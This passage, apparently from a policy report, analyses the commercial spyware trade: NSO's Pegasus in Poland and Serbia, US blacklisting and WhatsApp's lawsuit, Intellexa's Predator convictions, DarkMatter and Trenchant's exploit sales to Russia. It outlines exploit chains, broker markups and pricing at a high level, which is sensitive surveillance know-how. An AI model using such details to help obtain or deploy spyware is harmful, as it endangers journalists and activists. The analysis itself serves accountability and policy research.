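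The CBA lacked the passwords to many of the administrator accounts, so it could not check where all the data went. NSO updated and repaired the system remotely while surveillance continued. The prosecutors said that NSO had "full access to the system" during this work and could change the software. They concluded that NSO was technically able to reach the collected material, but they could not say whether it had obtained material from any particular case.

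On 2 December Tusk went further and wrote that NSO "had full access to the information collected in this way". Monroy notes that Tusk offered no evidence but may have been referring to a closed session of parliament the day before. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, confirmed that NSO had the technical means to access the information but did not say whether it had used them. Tusk has also called it "beyond any doubt" that NSO cooperates with Israeli intelligence, but no published finding shows that Polish data reached the Israeli government. Tusk is not a neutral source, since PiS is his main opponent and the surveillance covered his wife and daughter.

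NSO did not respond to reporters' questions about Tusk's claim. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, quotes NSO's 2024 denial of a similar accusation, in which a spokesman said that only clients operate the system and that "neither NSO nor its employees have access to the intelligence gathered". A former head of the CBA also insists, in The Yeshiva World's *PEGASUS CONTROVERSY*, that the Polish services had exclusive control of the system and its data.

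Bergman also told Varadarajan that he had found no evidence of a back door through which NSO could watch its clients. Each client's system keeps a log of the phone numbers attacked, but NSO can read it only if the client agrees, an arrangement Bergman compared to a bank safe with two keys. He added that some clients refuse any online connection to NSO because they fear Israeli spying. Poland allowed a connection, so NSO may have been able to see more there than elsewhere.

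Other evidence counts against NSO's denial. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company runs the servers that deliver the spyware and relay the data, and monitors its customers' systems. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that documents from WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO support the Polish findings.

The claim that only clients operate Pegasus is therefore hard to maintain for Poland. But the Polish side may never be able to establish whether anyone at NSO read the messages, because the CBA lacked the access needed to detect it. NSO had good reasons not to read them. Other governments would have stopped buying if they had found out, and knowledge of abuse could have made the company liable for it.

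### What the licence left to the buyer

Israel's licences determined which agency could buy Pegasus and, in some cases, which countries' phones it could attack. Bergman said the licences barred attacks on Israeli and American numbers, though Israel made an exception so that the FBI could test the system. It is fairly easy to build software that blocks a country's numbers, but not software that limits attacks to terrorists and serious criminals, because someone has to judge each target. The client made that judgment, and the 2007 law does not require clients to have their targets approved in Israel.

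Enforcement was weak for the same reason. DECA can inspect an Israeli exporter's premises, but it has no such power over an anti-corruption bureau in Warsaw. NSO can check a client's log after a complaint if the client cooperates. In Panama, Bergman said, the client's machine ended up in the ocean, with no backup. Israel can impose a powerful sanction by withdrawing the licence, which cuts off the supply of new exploits, but Polish authorities had already targeted 569 people by the time Israel removed Poland from the list.

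NSO and the Israeli government argue that licensed sales serve law enforcement because criminals and terrorists use encrypted apps that police cannot tap. The argument has some force. Bergman and Mazzetti, who are critical of the company, reported that Mexican officials used Pegasus in the hunt for the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán and that European investigators used it against terrorist plots and a child-abuse ring. NSO also says it has cut off several clients for misuse, losing more than $100 million in revenue.

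Critics reply that Israel licensed buyers whose records made abuse predictable. Bergman said there was never any question what kind of state Saudi Arabia was, and compared those who supplied it to a zookeeper who lets out a hungry lion and then blames the lion. In These Times' *How Israeli Spyware Endangers Activists Across the Globe* describes NSO as a "carrot" for attracting new friends for Israel. If a licence is partly a diplomatic gift, withdrawing it offends the recipient, which gives Israel a reason to overlook abuse. The renewals for Saudi Arabia fit this criticism well. Poland is a weaker example because it lost access, though only after American pressure on Israel and NSO.

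This criticism holds despite the lawful uses, since Israel could have licensed sales only to police forces under independent courts. The 2021 list was a partial step towards that. However, in October 2026 Citizen Lab and the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, reported spyware on the phones of the rector of the University of Belgrade and a lawyer in the organised-crime prosecutor's office. Citizen Lab identified it as Pegasus, although Serbia was not among the 37 countries reportedly on the 2021 list. The Hacker News compares the case to Poland's.

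## NSO Group and the United States: blacklist, lawsuit and American owners

The US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021, which means nobody may supply it with US goods or technology without a licence. About three weeks later, Israel shortened its list of permitted spyware customers. The United States has since restricted its own agencies' use of commercial spyware, and WhatsApp has won a lawsuit against NSO in California. American investors nevertheless bought NSO in 2025, and its new chairman wants to get it off the Entity List.

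### How the Entity List works

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies to list. It can list a company without a trial, needing only reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. An approved listing can still be delayed for political reasons. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), officials approved listing the AI company DeepSeek and many others, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

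NSO's listing covers everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary computers and software. Suppliers can apply for a licence but face a "presumption of denial", as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains. IAPP's *U.S. Commerce Department blacklists NSO Group amid phone hacking allegations* adds that the listing would stop American security companies and researchers from working with NSO, whose business depends on knowledge of software flaws.

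The list restricts what NSO can receive from the United States, but it does not freeze the company's assets or forbid Americans to buy its products or shares. It also does not automatically cover subsidiaries. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it soon suspended the rule, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

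The department said it listed NSO because foreign governments had used the company's spyware against officials, journalists, activists, embassy workers and others. Eleven US diplomats in Uganda were among the targets. NSO says Pegasus cannot attack American phone numbers, but Access Now (2026), a digital-rights group that filed a court brief with ten other organisations, points out that this does not protect Americans who use foreign numbers.

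### What the listing did to NSO

NSO owed about $500 million when the Commerce Department blacklisted it. The rating agency Moody's downgraded the debt that month and warned of a default. Isaac Benbenisti, whom NSO had just named its next chief executive, resigned before taking over. The New York Times reported that the company could no longer buy supplies such as Dell computers and Amazon cloud services. In 2022 Shalev Hulio stepped down as chief executive and NSO cut about 100 of its 700 jobs. His successor, Yaron Shohat, later testified that the company lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024.

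Losing American supplies probably hurt NSO less than losing the confidence of lenders and governments. NSO's own engineers write most of what it sells, but the company needed loans and government customers. Other events hurt it too. In July 2021 a group of newspapers published an investigation based on 50,000 phone numbers believed to be of interest to NSO's clients. Apple sued the company three weeks after the US blacklisted it, and Israel removed many possible buyers when it shortened its list of countries approved for export.

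Financial pressure can also make a spyware company less careful about its customers. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that NSO had nearly missed its payroll in November 2021 and that Hulio had proposed selling to riskier clients again to bring in money.

### American agencies as customers

The US government had also done business with NSO. The New York Times reported that the CIA paid for Djibouti to obtain Pegasus and that the FBI bought a licence to test it. NSO also showed the FBI a version called Phantom that could attack American phone numbers. FBI director Christopher Wray told Congress that the bureau wanted only to learn how criminals might use such a tool. But internal documents obtained by the newspaper show that some officials drafted guidelines for using the spyware in investigations. The FBI dropped the idea in July 2021.

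Five days after the listing, a company acting as a front for the US government signed a contract with an American affiliate of NSO for Landmark, a tool that locates phones without their owners' knowledge. When the New York Times revealed the deal in 2023, the White House said it knew nothing about it. The FBI investigated and found that one of its contractors, Riva Networks, had used the tool on the bureau's behalf. The bureau ended the contract and said Riva had misled it. Because the Entity List restricts sales to NSO rather than purchases from it, the deal may not have broken the export rules.

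In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris negotiated to buy NSO's hacking technology. Its representatives told NSO that US intelligence officials supported the plan, but the White House objected publicly and the talks ended. Parts of the US government evidently wanted the technology while the Commerce Department was punishing NSO.

### The 2023 order and Paragon

President Biden signed Executive Order 14093 in March 2023. It bars federal agencies from making operational use of commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or person. One sign of such a risk is that a foreign government has used the product to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents. The order names no companies. Agencies may still buy spyware to test it, and an agency head can waive the ban for up to a year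 in extraordinary circumstances.

The order was still in force in May 2026, when Access Now said it forbade federal use of Pegasus. It has had less effect on Paragon, an Israeli competitor whose Graphite spyware can read messages from encrypted apps. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary in September 2024, then paused it within weeks to check whether the contract complied with the order. AE Industrial Partners, a Florida investment firm, agreed to buy Paragon that December.

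In January 2025 WhatsApp said that Graphite had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. Some of the targets were Italian, and Paragon ended its contracts with Italy. ICE lifted the pause that August without a public explanation. The order may have allowed this, since it lets an agency consider whether a vendor has cut off an abusive client. But the agency that wants the spyware also decides whether it is safe to use. Summer Lee, a Democratic member of Congress, considers the Trump administration "broadly receptive" to commercial spyware (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce*).

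### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019, five months after discovering an attack on about 1,400 devices. NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's software and built a server that imitated the app. The server used WhatsApp's own system to send specially built messages that made a target's phone fetch Pegasus from another computer. The target did not have to answer a call or tap anything. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, notes that the messages passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019, which helped bring the case under American law.

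NSO first claimed immunity, arguing that its customers were foreign governments, which American courts generally cannot try, and that a company acting as their agent should share their protection. An American contractor can sometimes share its own government's immunity in a similar way. But an appeals court ruled in November 2021 that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act determines which entities can claim a foreign state's immunity, and that a private company such as NSO does not qualify. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2023, as the US government had advised. The government had noted that no foreign state had supported NSO's claim and that NSO, whose customers wanted secrecy, had not even named the states it said it worked for.

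Israel made the case harder to prove. Access Now reports that the Israeli government seized documents and that only Israeli citizens in Israel could view important computer code. Judge Phyllis Hamilton penalised NSO for failing to hand over evidence. In December 2024 she ruled, without a trial, that NSO had broken the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a similar Californian law and WhatsApp's terms of service. Court papers unsealed that November suggested that a client only entered a phone number and NSO's system carried out the remaining steps, although NSO had always said that its clients operate Pegasus. Polish investigators later made findings consistent with the court papers.

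In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and about $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO, about 376 times as much. The Supreme Court has said that the Constitution seldom allows a ratio above nine to one, and in October Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to that limit. The final judgment, including the compensation for losses, was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). Hamilton explained that courts had not yet seen enough smartphone surveillance cases to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious", according to Dawn's *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (2025). This reasoning favours the first companies taken to court in a new industry, however serious their conduct.

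### The injunction

Hamilton also issued a permanent injunction in October 2025. Without WhatsApp's written permission, NSO may not create WhatsApp accounts or develop, use or sell technology that interacts with the service. It must also destroy its existing code for doing so. NSO appealed and asked her to suspend the order in the meantime. CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work* sets out its main arguments:

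- Destroying the code would do permanent harm, because NSO could not recover it if it won the appeal.
- The order could put NSO out of business, while its competitors would face no such restriction.
- It appears to forbid collecting WhatsApp messages from a phone even if NSO's method never touches WhatsApp's servers.
- The federal hacking law exempts authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies, but the order would stop the FBI from licensing any existing version of Pegasus.

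The argument about destroying code is strong because a court could not restore the code later. The argument about the FBI is weaker because the exemption protects American agencies, whereas WhatsApp sued over attacks by foreign clients. The FBI has also never said it used Pegasus in an investigation. NSO's claim to need American business is weakened because it had to rely on future sales.

In December, Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction. She found that NSO had not made a strong case that it would win its appeal on liability, MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025) reports. NSO is also challenging the injunction and the damages, and both sides were still filing briefs in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

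On 8 June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt of court. An investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, had linked 23 new WhatsApp accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO. He said the accounts resembled earlier NSO test accounts in how they were registered, the devices they used and their connections to NSO's computers. WhatsApp withheld the details because they could show spyware companies how to avoid detection.

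Hamilton denied the request on 16 October. She ruled that a single statement without the underlying details was not "clear and convincing evidence" that NSO had disobeyed the injunction, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed it. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding the details. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Natalia Krapiva of Access Now as saying that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

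Krapiva's worry is reasonable, but a court can hardly punish a company on evidence it has no chance to contest. Judges can keep evidence secret from the public and limit which of the other side's lawyers and experts may see it. These protections would only reduce the risk, because someone working for NSO would still have to examine WhatsApp's methods.

People whose phones NSO's clients hacked have had less success in court than the platforms. Journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO in November 2022 over at least 226 infections. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, an appeals court revived it, and the district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026. The journalists will appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

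### American owners

In October 2025, NSO confirmed that American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds had put tens of millions of dollars into the company and taken control of it. The company was worth about $1 billion at its previous sale in 2019. It kept its headquarters in Israel and remains under Israeli export rules, so the new owners cannot decide alone whom to supply.

NSO has had an American owner before, and that did not prevent abuse. The San Francisco investment firm Francisco Partners owned the company from 2014 to 2019. Access Now recounts that in those years clients targeted Mexican journalists, Emirati activists and people close to Jamal Khashoggi with Pegasus.

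In November 2025 NSO made David Friedman, US ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term, its executive chairman. In *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (Kahana, 2025), he called the Biden administration's decision to punish NSO political and said he would work to reverse it. He also hopes to sell to American police forces, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump*. The article puts NSO's lobbying fees from 2020 to 2024 at a minimum of $7.6 million.

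Friedman's complaint of political bias is hard to reconcile with the attacks on American diplomats, which would worry either party. In May 2025, the second Trump administration also turned down a request to remove NSO from the list, though that was before the sale. The company was still on the list a year later. Miller Chevalier counted no removals in the first half of 2026, and no report of NSO's removal had appeared by early December.

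### Pegasus in Serbia

Cases reported in Serbia in 2026 help show whether this pressure changed how NSO's clients behave. On 2 September, Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reported that someone had infected a student protester's iPhone with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026. According to Starks's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026), this was one of 14 cases of spyware targeting that the SHARE Foundation had identified. The others included at least two infections with NoviSpy, a different program that investigators suspect Serbian authorities of installing.

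In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the student movement, had also been a victim of Pegasus in 2026. The evidence about the second man in the report, Rade Bajić, is weaker. He received a warning from Apple, which is a reliable sign that someone targeted him with spyware but does not identify the product. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reports that Bajić, as a prosecutor, had investigated a Belgrade development linked to Trump.

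The attack on the student came after the injunction and after NSO's sale to American investors. It used Apple's iMessage, so the injunction, which protects only WhatsApp, did not cover it. Citizen Lab has not established which government ordered the Pegasus attacks. Researchers had already reported Pegasus attacks on two Serbian journalists in early 2025. Repeated attacks in one country after public warnings make it hard to believe NSO's claims that its products are for fighting crime and terrorism and that it stops any abuse it discovers.

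Despite these cases, pressure on NSO may have had some effect. Nobody knows how many attacks its clients would have made without that pressure, and forensic researchers see only the phones that people bring to them. In Poland, the number of new Pegasus targets fell sharply after Israel shortened its export list. But the Serbian cases show that about four years after the US blacklisted NSO, the company could still produce a zero-click attack and still had a client that used Pegasus against political critics.

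### Which measures had most effect

Being placed on the Entity List did the most damage to NSO, and it probably pushed Israel to restrict sales. The listing was also quick, because the committee did not have to prove its case in court. But it put pressure on only one supplier, so clients could turn to competitors. NSO also had no clear way to get off the list by improving its conduct, only an incentive to lobby.

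The damages from WhatsApp's suit were small for this industry. According to evidence at the trial, NSO had charged European governments about $7 million to monitor 15 phones at a time, which is more than the whole judgment. The suit had a larger effect by forcing NSO to reveal how Pegasus worked and by establishing that a spyware company cannot claim its government clients' immunity. The injunction could also matter more than the damages if it makes WhatsApp too risky for NSO to attack, but so far WhatsApp has been unable to enforce it, and attackers can use other apps.

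The federal purchase ban took little existing revenue from NSO, but it affects how much spyware companies can hope to earn. The United States is a large potential customer, so vendors that want its business have reason to avoid clients who spy on journalists. This incentive weakens if agencies accept a vendor after a scandal, as ICE did with Paragon. A president can also revoke the ban, and the administration can take NSO off the Entity List without congressional approval. The Treasury has already lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, the consortium behind Predator, which The Record called "a stark reversal" of Biden's policy.

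## Intellexa, DarkMatter and Trenchant: how intrusion tools and skills reach new states

Many of NSO's competitors buy exploits from outsiders, hire people trained by intelligence agencies, or sell through middlemen, so a government has several ways to get a capability it lacks. Intellexa, a group of companies spread across Europe, sold finished spyware. DarkMatter, an Emirati company, hired former American intelligence staff. An executive at Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, stole exploits and sold them to a Russian broker.

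### From a flaw to a finished product

Google's *Buying Spying* (2024) describes four groups in the supply chain. Researchers find flaws and write exploits for them. Brokers and specialist suppliers resell the exploits. Spyware vendors combine the exploits with spyware, the servers that control it and software for sorting the stolen data. Government customers choose the targets and send the lure, such as a text message with a link.

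Vendors buy from outsiders partly because breaking into a modern phone often takes three or four zero-days. One exploit runs code inside an app, another escapes the app's isolated area, and a third takes control of the whole device. In December 2022 Google found an attack on Samsung phones in the UAE that used six flaws and was built with software from the Spanish firm Variston. Fixes for two of the flaws existed but had not yet reached Samsung's phones, so those two worked as well as zero-days.

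Middlemen can appear at any point. For *Mythical Beasts*, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) interviewed people in the trade, including some middlemen. They distinguish brokers, who usually sell a single component, from resellers, who take a finished product, sometimes rebrand it, and add training and technical support. Resellers can also get around legal obstacles to a sale. Bangladesh bans trade with Israel, but in 2018 it obtained Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand. An earlier *Mythical Beasts* report (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) identified ten middlemen who sold Pegasus to Mexican agencies, apparently under contracts that disguised both the product and NSO's part in the deal.

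### What each step costs

The best-known exploit prices are only advertisements. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million in 2019 and up to $9 million in 2024. SecurityWeek also reports that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has advertised $20 million. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation from court papers, leaks and press reports, separates such offers from documented deals, which are older and much cheaper, and estimates that brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum.

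| Step | Deal | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher to spyware vendor | Vitaliy Toropov to Hacking Team, for an exploit against Adobe Flash, 2013 | $45,000 |
| Researcher to US contractor, through a broker | An iPhone exploit, 2012 | $250,000, of which the broker kept 15 percent |
| Exploit supplier to government | Azimuth Security to the FBI, to unlock one iPhone, 2016 | $900,000 |
| Vendor to government | Hacking Team to Sudan's security service, 2012 | €960,000 |
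| Vendor to reseller | NSO to the reseller IDL, for Ghana, 2015 | $5.5 million |
| Reseller to government | IDL to Ghana's communications authority, for the same system | $8 million |

Toropov's sale was not exclusive, so he could sell the same exploit to others. Middlemen's margins vary widely. People in the trade told Roberts and her colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15 percent. But the reseller in Ghana added 45 percent, and the company that sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau added nearly $1.5 million.

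A researcher can also report a flaw to the software's maker for a reward. *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025) reports that Apple offers $2 million for an exploit chain comparable to those in commercial spyware, with bonuses that can more than double the sum. That is far more than the researchers in the table received, but less than the highest broker offers.

Two leaked Intellexa proposals show what the company offered governments. For €8 million, the customer could infect ten phones at a time, with up to 100 infections in all. Each infection required the target to tap a link. Intellexa would install the system, train its users and, for a year, replace any exploit that stopped working. The basic price covered only phones inside the customer's country with local SIM cards. Adding SIM cards from five other countries cost €1.2 million, and spyware that survived a restart cost another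 €3 million.

### Counting the buyers and sellers

The three main estimates of how many governments have bought intrusion tools measure different things. The Carnegie Endowment's 2023 inventory lists 74 governments that had dealt with commercial suppliers since 2011, 44 of them classed as autocracies. It draws on public material such as news reports and the findings of civil-society groups, so it misses any purchase that stayed secret. It also counts forensic tools, which police use to extract data from a phone they already hold.

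The British NCSC's estimates, of over 80 countries and later about 100, come from government assessments that do not name the countries. In a conference speech about the earlier assessment, the NCSC said its analysts had considered how sophisticated the products were, who had access to them and how easily others could get them. The analysts presumably have secret intelligence that Carnegie lacks, but outsiders cannot check their estimates. The increase from 74 to 100 is therefore poor evidence of how fast the market grew.

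Google was tracking about 40 spyware vendors in early 2024. Graham and her colleagues counted 561 entities in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, but most are not spyware makers, because the total includes investors, suppliers, holding companies and individuals. The researchers started with vendors that had advertised spyware or been linked to it by press reports, court records or leaks, then searched company registers for their owners and partners. Registers in Israel, India, the UAE and several other places reveal little, so the count is probably too low there. It may also include some companies that had closed, because the researchers treated a company as still active in 2024 unless they found evidence otherwise.

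The number of American investors in this sample rose from 11 to 31 in a year. Israel had 26 and Italy 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. These figures count investors rather than the amounts they invested, so they do not show whether Americans supply most of the industry's capital. One American firm invested in the Israeli vendor Candiru while Candiru was on the Entity List.

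### Intellexa: one seller in many countries

Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, founded the Intellexa alliance in 2019. It brought together Cytrox, which made the Predator spyware, and firms that intercepted Wi-Fi and mobile traffic or researched targets using public sources, so that a government could buy all of this from one seller.

The group operated first from Cyprus and then from Greece, and it had companies in Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia and the British Virgin Islands, which gave it a choice of home states. The Carnegie Endowment accuses Cyprus of knowingly letting surveillance companies exploit its lax rules, and the Greek government has admitted licensing exports of Predator to Madagascar. The structure also put distance between Intellexa and its customers. When Bangladesh bought surveillance technology in 2021, the Intellexa company Passitora sold it through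 Toru Group, a Swiss firm operating from the British Virgin Islands.

In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and five of the group's companies, the first time it had sanctioned people for trading in spyware. That September the Treasury added five more people and another company. These sanctions are harsher than a place on the Entity List, but Intellexa survived them. In December 2025 Google's analysts wrote that it was evading restrictions and "thriving", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025).

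On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two others, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. A US official told Reuters that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Less than two months later, a court in Athens convicted Hamou.

In 2022 the Greek public learned that the journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis had been targeted with Predator. Other targets included government ministers and military officers, according to ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*. Greek journalists attributed the surveillance to the national intelligence service, but the government denied using Predator. In July 2024 the Supreme Court cleared the service and political officials of wrongdoing, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare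 accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026).

On 26 February 2026 the Athens court found Dilian, Hamou and two other businessmen guilty of illegally accessing information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data. One of the two, Yiannis Lavranos, owned the Greek security firm that had bought Predator. The court sentenced each of the four to 126 years and eight months, though Maltezou and Souliotis report that they would serve at most eight years. It suspended the sentences pending an appeal. All four deny the charges. According to To Vima, prosecutors were also to examine possible espionage and Intellexa's alleged operations in Greece in 2023 and 2024.

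The verdict is rare because it punishes a spyware company's executives personally, but it did not establish who chose the targets. A private firm bought the spyware, which makes it harder to prove that any official was responsible. The same difficulty arises with the Emirati company that hired Colombians for Sudan.

### DarkMatter: hiring the people

The UAE bought some of its hacking capability by hiring Americans. At first an American contractor, CyberPoint, staffed a secret Emirati unit called Project Raven under a State Department licence. Around the start of 2016 the UAE moved the work to DarkMatter, a local company, and told the Americans to join it or leave.

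Reuters revealed the project in 2019 and reported that more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives had worked on it. The Americans found security flaws, prepared tools and planned operations, but an Emirati usually launched the attack so that the Americans could deny launching it. The targets included the emir of Qatar, the Yemeni Nobel laureate Tawakkol Karman, Emirati activists and some Americans.

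The unit's best tool, Karma, was a zero-click attack on iPhones. MIT Technology Review reported that an American company, Accuvant, had sold the UAE the exploit behind it for $1.3 million. Apple's software update of September 2016 made Karma much less useful, so DarkMatter's staff built Karma 2 around another flaw. In the summer of 2017 the FBI told Apple about that flaw, and Apple fixed it in August. Both tools still worked on phones that had not been updated.

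US law treats hacking for a foreign government as the export of a defence service, much as it treated MPRI's training courses in Croatia. Three managers who moved to DarkMatter, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, continued this work without a licence. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to break export and hacking laws, and settled the case in September 2021. The three agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them, cooperate with the FBI and accept a lifetime ban on US security clearances. They also accepted limits on future employment, including a bar on hacking jobs. In return, the Justice Department agreed to drop the charges if they complied for three years.

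Congress then restricted the employment of other former intelligence staff. A March 2022 law bars them, for 30 months after they leave, from security or intelligence work for a foreign government or a company that such a government controls or largely finances. They must also report such jobs for five years. Congress later made the ban permanent for a few countries, including China and Russia. The waiting period protects secrets that go out of date, such as current targets and unpatched flaws, but it does less to stop the transfer of skills, which last longer than 30 months.

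### Trenchant: selling to a rival

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency until the mid-2010s. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) describes how he then joined Linchpin Labs, which L3Harris later merged with Azimuth Security to form what became Trenchant. Azimuth had unlocked an iPhone for the FBI. Williams rose to general manager of Trenchant.

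Over three years Williams stole eight exploit components that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to the Russian broker under written contracts that also included payments for follow-on support. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the price at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and his employer's loss at $35 million. He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods.

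Prosecutors called the buyer "Company 3" in court, but CyberScoop found that the details they read out pointed to Operation Zero. On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. The Treasury also sanctioned a second broker, Advance Security Solutions, which operates in the UAE and Uzbekistan, according to SecurityWeek. The State Department acted under a previously unused law against the theft of American trade secrets, as Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* (2026) explains.

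Williams received a far heavier punishment than the DarkMatter managers, who never went to prison. He had stolen from his employer and sold to a broker that openly served the Russian government, whereas they had worked for a partner of the United States. His case also showed that export licensing does little to stop someone who sells stolen tools without applying for a licence.

The US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, said the tools would have let Russia reach millions of devices. Prosecutors have not said publicly which devices, if any, Russia attacked with them. The evidence of a wider leak is weaker. A reader's comment under Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Trenchant developed at least parts of Coruna, a set of iPhone attack tools that others later obtained. TechCrunch could not establish how the tools leaked.

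### Does the market equalise states' intelligence power?

This trade would make states more equal only if buyers gained something they could not build themselves, the gain lasted, and the leading intelligence powers lost some of their advantage.

Buyers do gain capabilities from commercial vendors. In 2023 Google's analysts discovered 25 zero-days that attackers were using, and attributed 20 of them to these vendors. They concluded that governments no longer had a monopoly on the most sophisticated tools, if they ever did. The 20 may overstate the vendors' share, because a careful state service is less likely to be caught. But Google also found that Intellexa had sold hacking software to at least eight governments, including those of Madagascar, Côte d'Ivoire and Armenia. None of these three is known for building its own phone exploits.

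Price limits the trade less than one might expect. Madagascar became a customer despite being one of the world's poorest countries. Roberts and her colleagues argue that middlemen's markups put the best tools out of reach of smaller states, which must be true of some products.

A system that monitors ten phones lets a small state read an opponent's messages, but it does not provide the satellites, undersea cable taps or thousands of analysts that a large intelligence service has. The United States spent $52.6 billion on its main intelligence programmes in 2013, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Its National Security Agency budgeted $25.1 million of that to buy software flaws, about three times the basic price of Intellexa's system.

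Whether the gain lasts depends on what the state bought. Exploits go out of date, and Intellexa's basic price covered replacements for only a year. People interviewed by Roberts and her colleagues said resold and older tools work less well because defenders are more likely to recognise them. A supplier can also cut off a customer that cannot write its own exploits, as happened to Poland.

The vendor may also be able to see what its customer is doing, so a state that buys spyware may expose its own secrets to a foreign company. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) analysed leaked company files, which Amnesty's technologists judged genuine, and found that Intellexa's staff could connect remotely to customers' systems, including some on government premises. Polish investigators reached a similar conclusion about NSO's technical access.

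This dependence is less serious for buyers as a group, because a buyer that can switch suppliers, as some did from Pegasus to Predator, depends more on the market than on any one firm. Hiring people may have longer-lasting benefits than buying a product, because local staff can learn from the new hires. When Apple fixed the flaw that Karma used, DarkMatter's staff could build a replacement themselves, although they still needed another exploit.

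Artificial intelligence could reduce buyers' dependence further. Google expects attackers to use it to find flaws and develop exploits faster. If that makes exploits cheap enough, some customers may no longer need a specialist vendor. But Google also expects defenders to use AI, so exploits may stop working sooner.

The evidence that leading states lose their advantage is mixed. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warns that commercial tools have made sophisticated attacks on Britain easier, and someone used Pegasus against American diplomats in Uganda. Leading states also train many of the people who later supply others. Dilian, Williams and the Americans at DarkMatter had all worked in or with the intelligence services of capable states. But Williams's exploits went to a broker serving Russia, which already had strong intelligence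 services, so they harmed the United States without strengthening weak states.

The leading states also benefit from the market. They buy exploits themselves, and those that host vendors can decide who else may buy. Israel gained diplomatic influence from Pegasus that it would not have had if every government could build its own. Lawfare's *Good News* argues that American investment gives the United States an opportunity to control the industry better. It does, but American ownership did not prevent abuse at NSO, and investment improves control only if the government uses its influence over investors.

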